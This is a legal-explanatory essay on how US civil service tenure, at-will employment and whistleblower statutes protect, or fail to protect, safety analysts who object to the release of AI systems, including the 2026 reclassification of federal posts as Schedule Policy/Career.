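# Civil service tenure and at-will employment as protection for dissenting safety analysts

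## Tenure, at-will employment and whistleblower law: three rules about dismissal

In the United States, three sets of rules determine whether an employer may dismiss a safety analyst who objects to its decisions. Civil service tenure covers most career employees of the federal government. The at-will rule covers most private employees, including staff at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whistleblower statutes apply in both sectors and protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

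In a hypothetical case, an analyst tests a system before its release, concludes that it is unsafe and writes a memo to her manager. The manager weighs the memo against the consequences of delay and approves the release. She takes her objection to the manager's superior and keeps objecting after the decision is final. Two months later, her employer dismisses her.

Suppose she works for a federal agency and has completed her probation. She then has tenure, which means she can keep the job unless the agency proves a legally sufficient reason for removing her. The statute defines that reason as "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) is the independent body that hears civil servants' appeals. According to its report *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015), the agency must normally give her its reasons in writing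 30 days ahead, consider her answer and defend the removal if she appeals. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that when the law requires cause for removal, the Constitution requires the government to tell the employee the charges and let her respond before it acts. She does not have to uncover the agency's real motive. If its file contains only her disagreement, expressed civilly and through the usual channels, the agency has little evidence to justify removing her.

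At an AI company, the same analyst without a fixed-term contract is an at-will employee, so either side may end the employment at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) gives the classic wording, that an employer may dismiss "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all". Her manager may dismiss her for refusing to stop arguing about the release, and need not show that the memo was wrong or that she was difficult to work with. A court will look only at whether the company acted for a forbidden reason, such as her race or religion or, in most states, her refusal to break the law.

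Whistleblower law adds retaliation to the forbidden reasons for dismissal. The question is whether a protected disclosure led to the dismissal, and whether the employee deserved to lose her job matters only as evidence on that point. A civil servant who takes her removal first to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which investigates retaliation, chooses the whistleblower route. Under the MSPB's rules, the employing agency then "need not prove its charges" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). She has to qualify for protection before the agency has to justify anything, whereas in a tenure appeal against the same removal the agency has to justify itself from the start.

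### Dissent and protected disclosure

Dissent is professional disagreement with a decision, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A protected disclosure is a report that meets a whistleblower statute's conditions on content, recipient and basis, which makes it unlawful to punish the person who made it. The comparison between federal agencies and AI companies depends on this distinction. Whistleblower law covers only protected disclosures, but tenure can protect plain dissent, because an agency needs cause to dismiss a tenured employee and disagreement alone is weak cause.

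Section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets the conditions for protecting a civil servant's disclosure. The employee must reasonably believe that it reveals a breach of a law or regulation, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily learn, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The employee can make the disclosure to almost anyone, including a supervisor, unless a law specifically prohibits it or an executive order requires secrecy for defense or foreign affairs. Material of that sort must go to an authorized recipient, such as an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Congress excluded communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions, unless the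 employee reasonably believes that they reveal one of the listed wrongs or dangers.

The case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, shows how finely judges apply these conditions. In 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force was short of officers, and the Department of the Interior removed her the following year. The MSPB at first treated all her statements as a policy disagreement on which reasonable minds might differ. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviewed the Board's decision, rejected that test for warnings about public safety. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), it reached opposite results on two of her remarks. It protected her statement that accidents were up on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four, because she had named a harm that had already happened and given its cause. It did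 not protect her statement in the same article that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because this disclosed a budget request but no danger.

Her case also shows a limit of tenure. The court let stand two charges that she had disobeyed a supervisor's instructions and bypassed the chain of command. Those incidents were months old, and the department had taken no disciplinary action over them until she spoke out. Tenure may protect an employee's opinions without protecting disobedience, so an agency that wants to get rid of a dissenter can search her past for instances of disobedience.

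### The contributing-factor test

Employers seldom give whistleblowing as the reason for a removal, so an employee who made a protected disclosure has to link the disclosure to the removal. Under the federal contributing-factor test, she must show that the disclosure played some part in the employer's action. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

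Suppose the federal analyst tells her agency's inspector general on March 3 that a fault in the system has injured two testers and that the system is about to be released to the public with the same fault. Her manager learns of her disclosure on March 5. On March 20 he proposes her removal, citing four late reports in the past year.

The analyst must first show that her disclosure qualifies for protection and that it was a contributing factor in her dismissal. She must prove both by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a contributing factor as any disclosure that affects the decision, so it need not be the main reason. As the D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted, she can rely on circumstantial evidence, including proof that an official acted shortly after learning of the disclosure.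 A gap of fifteen days would be good evidence.

The burden then shifts to the agency, which must meet a higher standard. It must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed her over the late reports alone, and that evidence must produce a "firm belief" in the judge's mind. Suppose the judge thinks this is 60 percent likely. The agency would win under a preponderance standard, but it loses here because the judge does not hold a firm belief. (The regulation attaches no percentage to either standard; the figure only illustrates the gap.) The agency would have a stronger case if records showed that it had removed other people for four late reports, or that the manager had started the paperwork in January.

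The MSPB describes an airport screener, Aquino, who reported what he believed was a danger to aviation safety. His supervisor learned of the report the same day and a few days later accused him of inattention to his duties, for which the agency removed him. Other screeners who had committed similar offenses but had not blown the whistle kept their jobs. In 2014 the Board ordered the agency to cancel the removal. An employee who passes the first step can still lose at the second. In another case, an MSPB administrative judge found that an employee's safety disclosures had contributed to the loss of his smoke-jumping duties, but that the agency had met its burden of showing it would have withdrawn those duties anyway. Much also depends on whether the judge considers all the evidence. In *Whitmore v. Labor*, the employer blamed disruptive and insubordinate behavior, while the employee blamed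 his disclosures. The Federal Circuit faulted the Board for excluding or ignoring evidence that the employee had offered.

The same test applies to some private employees. *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) concerned a statute that protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The Supreme Court held that the employee must prove that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, but need not prove "retaliatory intent", by which it meant something like animus. A manager who dismisses an analyst because the project is easier to run without her can still have retaliated, even if the manager bears her no ill will.

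All this helps only someone who has made a protected disclosure. If the analyst had merely argued that there was too little testing, her claim would fail at the first step, and nobody would ask whether the late reports were a pretext for dismissing her.

### Where the rules came from

Until 1883, a new administration could replace federal staff with its supporters. The Pendleton Act of that year introduced hiring by competitive examination. It covered about 10 percent of federal workers at first and, according to Government Executive's *Historical Roots* (1999), gave them no procedural rights against dismissal. In 1897, President McKinley ordered that workers in examined posts could be removed only for just cause and on written charges, but abuses continued.

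Statutory tenure came out of a dispute about safety. Railway mail clerks sorted letters in old wooden cars, and in 1909 alone the work killed 27 of them and seriously injured 98. Postmasters general and presidents had forbidden civil servants to take such matters to Congress except through the head of their department. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Gags and Grievance* describes how a clerk named Urban Walter founded a magazine, the *Harpoon*, to publicize the dangers, and how the Post Office responded by accepting a resignation he had never offered. Senator Robert La Follette told the Senate similar stories, including one about an employee who lost his job after telling the press about conditions that had killed four people. The Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912 then required a cause and written reasons for every removal from the classified service, and affirmed the right of civil servants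 to give information to Congress.

Under the Act, nobody outside the agency judged whether the cause for a dismissal was good enough. As late as 1937, the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw the system, was telling employees that it would check the procedure and leave the merits to the employing officer. Veterans gained a right of appeal in 1944, but agencies often disregarded the results until Congress made them binding in 1948. President Kennedy extended the right to the rest of the competitive service in 1962. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 created the MSPB, wrote notice, reply and appeal into law, and prohibited retaliation for whistleblowing. Congress can still narrow this protection. A president can also narrow it within limits, as with Schedule Policy/Career, the class of career posts without tenure that the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026)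 describes.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 let employees who had suffered retaliation take their own cases to the MSPB and introduced the contributing-factor test. Among other changes, a 2012 enhancement act extended protection from disclosing "a violation" of law to disclosing "any violation", and barred agencies from enforcing nondisclosure agreements unless the agreements state that whistleblower rights override them (U.S. Code, 2020, amendment notes). The 2012 act also let employees go to the MSPB when an agency had punished them for refusing an order to break the law.

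Private employers had meanwhile gained more freedom to dismiss workers. English common law treated a hiring of indefinite length as a hiring for one year. In the late nineteenth century American courts replaced that presumption with at-will employment, which lawyers called "Wood's Rule" after an 1877 treatise by Horace Wood. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, quotes a much-cited railroad case of the period in which the judges defended dismissal "even for bad cause" on the ground that workers had an equal right to quit. Muhl recounts that the Illinois Supreme Court rejected this argument from equal rights in 1981, reasoning that employees of large corporations develop specialized skills that are hard to sell elsewhere. From 1959 onward courts made exceptions to the at-will rule, and from the 1960s Congress added bans on discrimination, but the rule itself survived.

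### Why a safety analyst's case is hard

Whistleblower statutes work best for wrongs that someone has already committed, but a safety analyst mostly warns about harm that has not happened. To decide whether a danger is "substantial and specific", the Federal Circuit considers how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. A disclosure should get no protection if the danger could arise only under speculative or improbable conditions, and near-term harm counts for much more than distant harm.

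Vaughn Standley, an engineer in the Department of Energy's office for detecting nuclear explosions, faced this test. He had urged his supervisor to field a new generation of a satellite sensor that the supervisor was thinking of defunding, and he claimed retaliation after missing a promotion. In *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), the Federal Circuit called the matter a policy dispute. The Board had conceded that a weaker ability to detect nuclear blasts in space could affect public safety, but Standley had not quantified the harm or its likelihood. The decision sets no precedent, and he had not lost his job. Still, few reported cases come closer to the position of an AI safety analyst. The demand for numbers is a problem for her because an honest estimate of a catastrophe may be 1 or 2 percent over several years, which a judge could read as improbable and remote, however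 large the harm.

Warnings about future harm sometimes qualify for protection. In 1992 the MSPB protected a designer of body armor who had said that real mines were far more powerful than the threat level he had been told to design for. In 2008 the Federal Circuit let a case proceed in which an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons had objected to putting unqualified staff in charge of safety. Both employees had described in detail how the harm would occur. An analyst who can trace a particular failure from a test result to an injury therefore has a stronger claim than one who reports, perhaps correctly, that nobody understands the system well enough to release it.

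Her evidence is also often confidential. A civil servant who gives classified test results to a newspaper loses the statute's protection, even if the statute would have protected her for giving the same results to an inspector general. At an AI company, the results belong to the employer, and outsiders who might confirm her judgment cannot see them.

Finally, the release may be legal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that novel AI risks often involve no clear violation of law, while California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of violations. Under that statute alone, an analyst in San Francisco who warned the state about a dangerous but lawful release would have no claim if her employer dismissed her for it. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects some employees more broadly.

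## What federal law promises a civil servant who dissents

Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which governs the civil service, protects a tenured analyst in two ways. Chapters 75 and 43 restrict how an agency may remove her, whatever she has said. Section 2302 forbids the agency from punishing her for making certain disclosures or exercising certain legal rights. An analyst who has only disagreed with a decision relies mainly on the restrictions on removal, while one who has reported a danger or a violation of a rule can also use section 2302.

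### Removal for misconduct and for poor performance

Chapter 75 deals with misconduct, but its standard of cause is broad enough that agencies can also use it for poor performance. The U.S. Code's *Actions covered* lists removals, suspensions of more than 14 days, cuts in grade or pay, and short furloughs. The next section gives the employee at least seven days to answer the agency's reasons, orally and in writing. She may submit affidavits and bring a lawyer, and the agency must explain its decision in writing. Reprimands and transfers are not on the list, so a manager can take an analyst off the system she is worried about without following these procedures.

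If a civil servant appeals her removal, the agency must prove to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), by a preponderance of the evidence, that she did what it charged her with. It must also show that her conduct affects the efficiency of the service and that removal is a reasonable penalty. The last requirement can protect a dissenter whose offense is real but small. Suppose an analyst with twelve years of good ratings sends her memo to another office after her manager has told her not to. Even if the agency proves the charge, the Board may reduce her removal to a suspension.

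From the early 1980s, the Board required agencies in every such case to weigh the twelve Douglas factors, which include the seriousness of the offense and the employee's disciplinary record. The Board dropped that requirement in 2026 with its rule *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct*. The Board will now judge penalties case by case on the "totality of the circumstances", FedManager reports in *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals*. A clean record can still help the analyst, but she may find it harder to challenge an agency for giving it little weight.

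Chapter 43 deals only with unacceptable performance. As the MSPB explains, an agency can remove an employee for failing a single "critical element" of her job if it has told her the standards in writing, warned her that she is falling short and given her a reasonable chance to improve. Under the U.S. Code's *Actions based on unacceptable performance* (2024), the agency must list specific instances of poor work, and it can rely only on those from the year before the notice. Someone senior to the official who proposed the removal must agree to it, unless the head of the agency proposed it. Chapter 75 has no one-year limit, so an agency that alleges misconduct can cite older incidents.

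Meeting these conditions takes a manager some effort, but the agency can then win an appeal more easily. Section 7701 of Title 5 requires only "substantial evidence" for a performance removal, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept even if other reasonable people would disagree. The Board also cannot substitute a lighter penalty. Suppose one critical element of the analyst's job is to write reports that are "complete and useful to decision-makers", and her manager fails her because her report dwelt on unlikely accidents. If the judge thinks the report was probably good, the agency would lose a misconduct case, but under chapter 43 it wins if a reasonable reader could side with the manager. Where experts have not settled how to test a system, a manager can defend many criticisms of a safety report under this standard.

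The analyst may also get less time to improve. In July 2026 the Board and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, published a proposal called *Promoting Employee Accountability*. OPM says the proposal would set a default improvement period of 30 days. An analyst whose evaluations each take three months could not finish one in that time.

Some removals fall under neither chapter. Chapter 75 excludes "suitability" actions, in which OPM decides that someone is unfit for federal employment. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings*, reports that OPM gave itself power in the summer of 2026 to remove employees of any agency over suitability and conduct, with most avenues of appeal closed.

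### What an analyst may report, and to whom

Section 2302(b)(8) protects some warnings that turn out to be wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that an employee has to show only that she reasonably believed someone broke a law, not that anyone did. The protection also covers reports of a violation that has not happened yet, if it is "real and immediate", so she does not have to wait for the breach before giving a protected warning.

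This protection helps an analyst whose agency has written rules about testing. Suppose its regulations require an independent test before any release, and she learns on Monday that it will release a system on Friday without one. She can report the planned violation that day. She would need to estimate how likely the system is to hurt anyone only if she reported it as a danger to the public. The statute does not cover trivial or inadvertent violations, but skipping a safety test is unlikely to count as one.

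Before 2012, the Federal Circuit had denied whistleblower protection to much of what analysts ordinarily do. It held in *Huffman* (2001) that reporting misconduct to the wrongdoer does not count as a disclosure, and in *Meuwissen* (2000) that disclosing information already known is not protected. An analyst who told her manager that the manager's own release plan broke the rules could have lost her claim under *Huffman*, and also under *Meuwissen* if the plan's defects were common knowledge in the office. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overturned both holdings. It also made clear that a disclosure can qualify even if the employee made it orally or off duty, or had a questionable motive.

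The law can protect disclosures to journalists, unless the information is secret in one of the ways the statute recognizes. *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) narrowed those exceptions. Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights. In 2003, soon after briefing its marshals about a possible hijacking plot, the Transportation Security Administration canceled their overnight missions from Las Vegas. A supervisor told MacLean that the agency wanted to save on hotels and that nothing could be done. MacLean told a reporter, members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision. In 2006, after identifying him as the source, it fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", whose release its regulations prohibited.

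The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean. The statute withholds protection from disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the Court held that this phrase does not include an agency's own rules and regulations. As the Congressional Research Service notes, even a statutory ban does not remove protection if it leaves the agency discretion over what to keep secret. An agency therefore cannot strip an analyst of protection by marking her test results "internal use only". If an executive order makes the results secret, she can still take them to OSC or the inspector general. She can also take them to Congress, but only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified them and they reveal no intelligence sources or methods.

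The 2012 Act also protects disclosures of censorship, which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". A safety analyst is protected only if she reasonably believes that the censorship is causing, or will cause, one of the wrongs or dangers on the statute's usual list. If her manager deletes a failure rate from a report so that officials will approve a system that injures its users, she can report the deletion. She probably has no claim under this provision if he cuts a paragraph in which she recommended further study.

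Section 2302(b)(9) protects employees' actions as well as their disclosures. An agency may not punish an employee for filing a complaint or grievance, testifying for a colleague who has done so, or refusing an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation. It also may not punish her for giving information to OSC, the inspector general or any other part of the agency responsible for internal investigation or review. She must do this lawfully, but the U.S. Code does not require the information to show anything in particular, so the MSPB has read the provision to protect disclosures to an inspector general whatever their content.

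The protection for disclosures to an inspector general may be the most useful part of the statute for an analyst whose objection is plain dissent. Her memo to her manager may be unprotected because it reveals no wrongdoing, but the statute forbids the agency to punish her for sending the same memo to the inspector general. She would still have to show that she was dismissed for sending it there. If her manager had already decided to dismiss her for the memo he received, the provision would not help.

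### From OSC to the MSPB and the courts

In the earlier example, a manager proposed an analyst's removal on March 20, after she had gone to the inspector general. The 30-day notice period ends on April 19. If she loses her job that day, she has until May 19 to appeal directly to the MSPB. The agency must prove its charges there, and she can raise retaliation as a defense. That defense can defeat the removal even if the agency proves its charges, and it offsets the low standard of proof in chapter 43.

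She can go to OSC instead. If she complains on April 27, OSC must acknowledge the complaint by May 12. It then has until December 23, 240 days after she complained, to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the agency retaliated, unless she agrees to give it longer. From August 25, after 120 days, she can take the case to the Board without waiting for OSC to finish. If OSC closes the case, she has 65 days from the date of its letter to go to the Board, or 60 days from receiving the letter if that is later.

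Unlike a direct appeal, a complaint to OSC involves an outside agency that can ask the Board to keep the analyst in her job while it investigates. One Board member can order a 45-day stay, and must do so within three days of the request unless a stay would be inappropriate on the facts. The full Board can extend the stay. A stay could matter more to a safety analyst than any later remedy, because she might still be at work when officials decide whether to release the system. Reinstatement two years later would restore her salary, but the public would already have been using the system for two years.

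If OSC concludes that the agency retaliated, OSC reports this to the agency and recommends a correction. It can petition the Board if the agency does not act within a reasonable time, but the Board found in 2008 that OSC typically obtains corrections by negotiation. If OSC drops the case, the analyst can take it to the Board herself through an "individual right of action." The Board will consider only matters she has already raised with OSC, so she cannot rely at this stage on a disclosure she left out of her complaint. The Board cannot hold OSC's decision to drop the case against her. She needs only a plausible, specific allegation to have her case heard, but she must then prove it.

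An employee who wins can get her job back with back pay, and the Board can order the agency to cover her medical costs, legal fees and other losses. If the agency opened or prolonged an investigation of her in retaliation, she can recover what that cost her. OSC can also seek to have the manager fined, dismissed or barred from federal employment for up to five years.

Either outcome can be appealed in court, but judges overturn the Board only if its decision was arbitrary, unlawful, reached without following required procedure, or unsupported by substantial evidence. Until 2012, nearly all such cases went to the Federal Circuit. Congress believed the court had read the statute too narrowly, so it let employees choose another court of appeals.

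The Board and the courts can take far longer than the deadlines for OSC suggest. Francis Yomi, a Navy technician, resigned in 2014 after the Navy told him it was going to dismiss him. He complained to OSC in September 2016 and took his case to the Board in July 2017. The Board had too few members to decide appeals for five of the years that followed, and it issued its final order in January 2024. The Federal Circuit ruled against him in August 2025 (*Yomi v. MSPB*).

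### How the Board judges the agency's defense

When an agency argues that it would have removed a whistleblower anyway, the Board applies the Carr factors, named after a 1999 Federal Circuit decision. It considers the strength of the agency's evidence for the removal, the strength of any motive to retaliate among the officials involved, and how the agency has treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers.

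The analyst's manager blamed four late reports. To judge the strength of that evidence, the Board would ask whether the deadlines were firm and whether anyone complained when she missed them. It would assess the manager's motive by asking what he stood to lose from her disclosure. If he had approved the release himself, she had accused him of exposing the public to a fault that had already injured two testers. The Board would then look at how the agency treated other analysts who turned in late reports.

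A specialist may have no comparable colleagues. The Congressional Research Service cites decisions holding that an agency need not produce evidence on every factor but bears the risk if it has none on one of them. The Board weighs the factors together, so an agency with thorough records of bad work can win even if the manager had an obvious motive to retaliate.

This evidence may get only one close examination. FedManager's *Federal Circuit* reports on a May 2026 decision in a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court held that the full Board may adopt an administrative judge's analysis of the Carr factors without repeating it, and that flaws in the investigation that led to the charges cannot by themselves overturn a removal.

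### Disagreement, gross mismanagement and disobedience

The exclusion for lawful policy decisions, which Congress added in 2012, applies only when all an analyst reports is that she would have decided differently, as in "we should have run more tests." If she reports that the agency tested a different version of the system from the one it is about to release, that fact could show a danger or serious mismanagement, and the exclusion does not apply merely because the release is also a policy decision.

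A release decision made under uncertainty seldom qualifies as "gross mismanagement", even though that category seems the natural one for a reckless but legal release. The MSPB defines gross mismanagement as something that managers do, or fail to do, that is seriously likely to damage the agency's ability to do its work. For a lawful policy, the Federal Circuit has also required an error so serious that it "is not debatable among reasonable people". An analyst who has noticed something her colleagues missed will find this especially hard to show, because her colleagues are reasonable people who disagree with her.

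It is unclear how far this stricter test still applies. The Senate committee responsible for the 2012 Act worried that the test could force employees to prove that the mismanagement had actually occurred. Since *Webb v. Department of the Interior* (2015), the Board has asked whether the employee reasonably believed that her information showed gross mismanagement. But the Federal Circuit quoted the stricter test again in Yomi's case in 2025. He had told his superiors that they should choose job applicants on merit and not at management's discretion, and the court held that mere differences of opinion do not amount to gross mismanagement. The decision sets no precedent, and Yomi's complaint was weak under any test, but an analyst cannot safely assume that the court has abandoned the stricter one.

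The law protects disobedience much less than disagreement. An agency can remove a tenured employee for insubordination, which is the willful refusal to obey an order that a superior was entitled to give. The MSPB generally expects employees to obey first and complain afterward, with exceptions for orders that would put them in danger or cause irreparable harm. An analyst whose manager tells her to stop arguing and finish the paperwork for a release is safer doing the paperwork and sending her objection to the inspector general, because refusing would give the agency a charge that it can prove.

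Under section 2302, a civil servant may refuse an order that would require her to break the law. In 2016 the Federal Circuit read "law" in this provision to mean only statutes, and Congress responded the next year by adding rules and regulations. That change matters to technical staff, whose duties mostly come from regulations. But the provision lacks the words "reasonably believes", which protect an honest mistake in a disclosure. An analyst who refuses to sign a safety certificate because she has misread the regulation may therefore be treated as insubordinate.

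### Employees with less protection, or none

New employees do not have tenure. Chapter 43 excludes competitive-service employees on probation, and most of them cannot use chapter 75 either. Section 2302 does cover them, and the U.S. Code requires agencies to tell them about their whistleblower rights during probation. Yomi could bring a retaliation claim through OSC even though he had worked for the Navy for less than two months. But a probationer who has only disagreed with her manager has very little protection. OPM's December 2025 proposal, *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, would limit the grounds on which probationers can appeal dismissal.

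An analyst on a fixed term of more than a year can gain appeal rights after serving a year. These rights protect her from removal during the term, but the agency does not have to show cause for letting the appointment expire. Section 2302 also forbids an agency to "fail to take" a personnel action in reprisal, so she can argue that the agency refused to renew her because of a protected disclosure, but she cannot make this argument if she only expressed dissent.

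Section 2302 and chapter 75 both exclude posts of a policy-making or confidential character. Section 2302 also excludes the main intelligence agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The president can add other units whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the personnel action in dispute. Other laws cover some of these employees. According to the GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, FBI staff have their own statutory protection, and the Justice Department handles their complaints. Contractors' employees also have a separate statute.

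Even an employee with full coverage can suffer harm that the Board cannot reverse. Courts have repeatedly held that the loss of a security clearance is not a "personnel action" under section 2302. An agency can revoke an analyst's clearance and then remove her because her job requires one, and the Board may not examine whether the revocation was justified. An investigation usually doesn't count as a personnel action either. In 2022, however, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, made an exception in an Energy Department case where the agency had put the employee on leave and begun to remove him.

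### Speech as part of the job

An analyst whom the statutes don't protect might turn to the First Amendment. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which concerned a teacher's letter to a newspaper, the Supreme Court held that public employees keep some freedom to speak as citizens on matters of public concern. Courts weigh that freedom against the government's interest in providing services efficiently.

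*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) excluded most professional advice from this protection. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles County prosecutor, concluded that a sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations, and he wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His superiors went ahead with the prosecution, and he said that they later reassigned him, moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had no First Amendment claim because he had written the memo as part of his official duties and not as a citizen.

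Under the ruling, the Constitution does not protect a safety analyst when she writes a memo about whether a system is safe, because her agency pays her to write such memos. It might protect a letter she writes to a newspaper on the same subject, depending on the balancing test. She therefore has the least constitutional protection when she raises a concern in a memo, which is presumably how her employer would prefer to hear it.

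Section 2302 offers broader protection, because it can cover a disclosure an employee makes in the normal course of her duties. But if her principal job is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing", she must demonstrate that the agency acted in reprisal for the disclosure. This requirement applies most clearly to internal investigators. A safety analyst investigates hazards, which are not usually anyone's wrongdoing, so the ordinary rules should apply to her. The requirement is more likely to apply to an inspector who checks whether others have followed safety regulations.

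### Formal dissent channels

Some agencies invite disagreement that whistleblower law does not cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has a program for "differing professional opinions" under its Management Directive 10.159. An employee can use it to challenge a management decision, a policy position or the prevailing staff view on a technical matter. She does not have to allege that anyone broke a rule or show that the danger is imminent.

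The dissenting employee first tries to settle the matter informally and then submits her opinion in writing. The agency appoints a panel of three to review it, including one member from a list she proposes. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides what to do and explains the decision to her. She can appeal to a higher level and can ask the agency to make the case file public. A separate "non-concurrence" process lets employees decline to endorse a document and put their reasons on record before the agency issues it. The State Department has had a Dissent Channel for objections to foreign policy since 1971.

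These programs give a dissenter things a court would not, chiefly an answer to her technical concern from people who understand the subject. A retaliation claim settles whether the agency mistreated her and may never address whether the system was safe. But the agency keeps the final decision, and the programs' bans on reprisal come from its own policy. If a manager punishes her for using a program, she has to show that section 2302 covers her case. Her submission may qualify as a protected disclosure if it reveals a specific danger. She might also argue that she is protected because the panel is a part of the agency responsible for internal review, though it is less clear that a technical panel counts.

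She could instead treat her submission as a complaint or grievance, but her right to file it would have to come from a law, rule or regulation, and an internal directive may not be enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that an employee cannot use an individual right of action over a complaint unrelated to whistleblower retaliation. She would therefore depend on the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) to take up a bad transfer or a lost promotion. If she has tenure, the agency still has to show cause under chapter 75 or meet the conditions of chapter 43 to remove her.

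## How a president can remove tenure or control the appeals board

How well Title 5 protects an analyst depends on whether it covers her position and how well the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) enforces it. A president can change both without Congress repealing any law. Since 2025, President Trump has moved about 8,000 career employees into positions without tenure, and the courts have let him dismiss a Board member at will. His administration has also dismissed tenured employees by citing only the Constitution, arguing that Congress had no power to protect them.

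### From Schedule F to the June 2026 order

Reclassification works through the exclusion in chapter 75 and section 2302, which covers posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Title 5 does not define those words. In October 2020, President Trump applied them to career staff through Executive Order 13957, which created Schedule F for posts of that character whose holders would normally stay on when a new president took office. Few agencies had submitted lists of posts before President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

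Biden's Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then tried to make the maneuver harder to repeat. Its 2024 rule let an employee appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) if her agency moved her into the excepted service, which is outside the ordinary competitive hiring rules, and claimed that she would lose her appeal rights. She could also appeal if the agency failed to give her the required notice of what she would lose. But a later administration could rescind the rule as easily as OPM had issued it. Trump restored his order on January 20, 2025, as Schedule Policy/Career, and OPM withdrew the appeal right on February 6, 2026. In its *Appellate Jurisdiction Update* (2026), the MSPB deleted the right from its own regulations, explaining that it had no discretion in the matter.

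OPM's February rule also took these posts out of chapter 43, which Congress allows OPM to do by regulation. The rule left the choice of posts to the president. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts do not treat the president as an agency, so he need not invite public comment before he reclassifies anyone. His opponents may also be unable to challenge his choices under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law courts usually use to strike down poorly reasoned agency decisions.

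On June 3, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14410, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), which moved every post listed in its appendix into Schedule Policy/Career and gave agencies seven days to tell the people who held them. The law professor Nick Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted over 4,800 positions at 54 agencies. About 8,000 people held them, because several employees can occupy the same position. OPM had first estimated that the schedule could cover as many as 50,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026).

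OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that 97 percent of the posts were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale. Defense One (2026) noted that outsiders have had trouble checking such figures because the appendix identifies posts by agencies' internal codes. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported that in July more than 50 Democratic lawmakers demanded better documentation.

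The order affected some agencies far more than others. The Office of Management and Budget, with 518 employees, had 137 positions on the list, while the Department of Agriculture, with over 74,000, had 81. Most of the titles were managerial. Bednar also found epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose jobs are the closest on his list to a safety analyst's. He could not tell from the appendix what policy work, if any, they did.

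More posts may follow, as the June order lets agency heads ask OPM to recommend additions to the president if they explain their reasons in writing. An unnamed official said in June that there were no plans to move further job titles, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. But *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reported that by August the department was looking for more posts to convert.

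The administration also reads the statutory phrase broadly enough to include "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations and other unpublished policy proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service. An analyst whose test results go into a draft safety regulation could fit that description without deciding any policy.

### What a reclassified analyst loses

If the president adds the analyst's post to the schedule, the analyst loses the removal procedures of chapters 75 and 43 and her appeal to the MSPB. The manager who approved the release could then dismiss her for her memo and openly give that as the reason.

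A reclassified analyst also loses the protection of section 2302, so the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) can no longer investigate retaliation against her or seek a stay. Reclassification therefore removes her protection for both plain dissent and protected disclosures. In this respect she has less protection than an at-will employee of a publicly traded company who reports fraud, who can still sue for retaliation.

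The analyst's remaining protection is a ban that her own agency enforces. The 2020 order, which Trump restored in 2025, requires agencies to make rules against the same practices that section 2302 prohibits. A conscientious agency may enforce its rules well, but if the analyst has accused the agency's leaders of hiding a danger, she must rely on people who answer to those leaders to investigate her complaint. She cannot appeal to an outside board, and Trump's June order expressly creates no right that she could enforce in court.

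The June order also changed the rules on severance pay. A reclassified employee can qualify for it unless the agency tells her in writing that it is dismissing her for misconduct or unacceptable performance. The agency can therefore avoid paying severance by writing "unacceptable performance" instead of giving no reason, and the MSPB will not check whether that description is true.

### The argument over accountability

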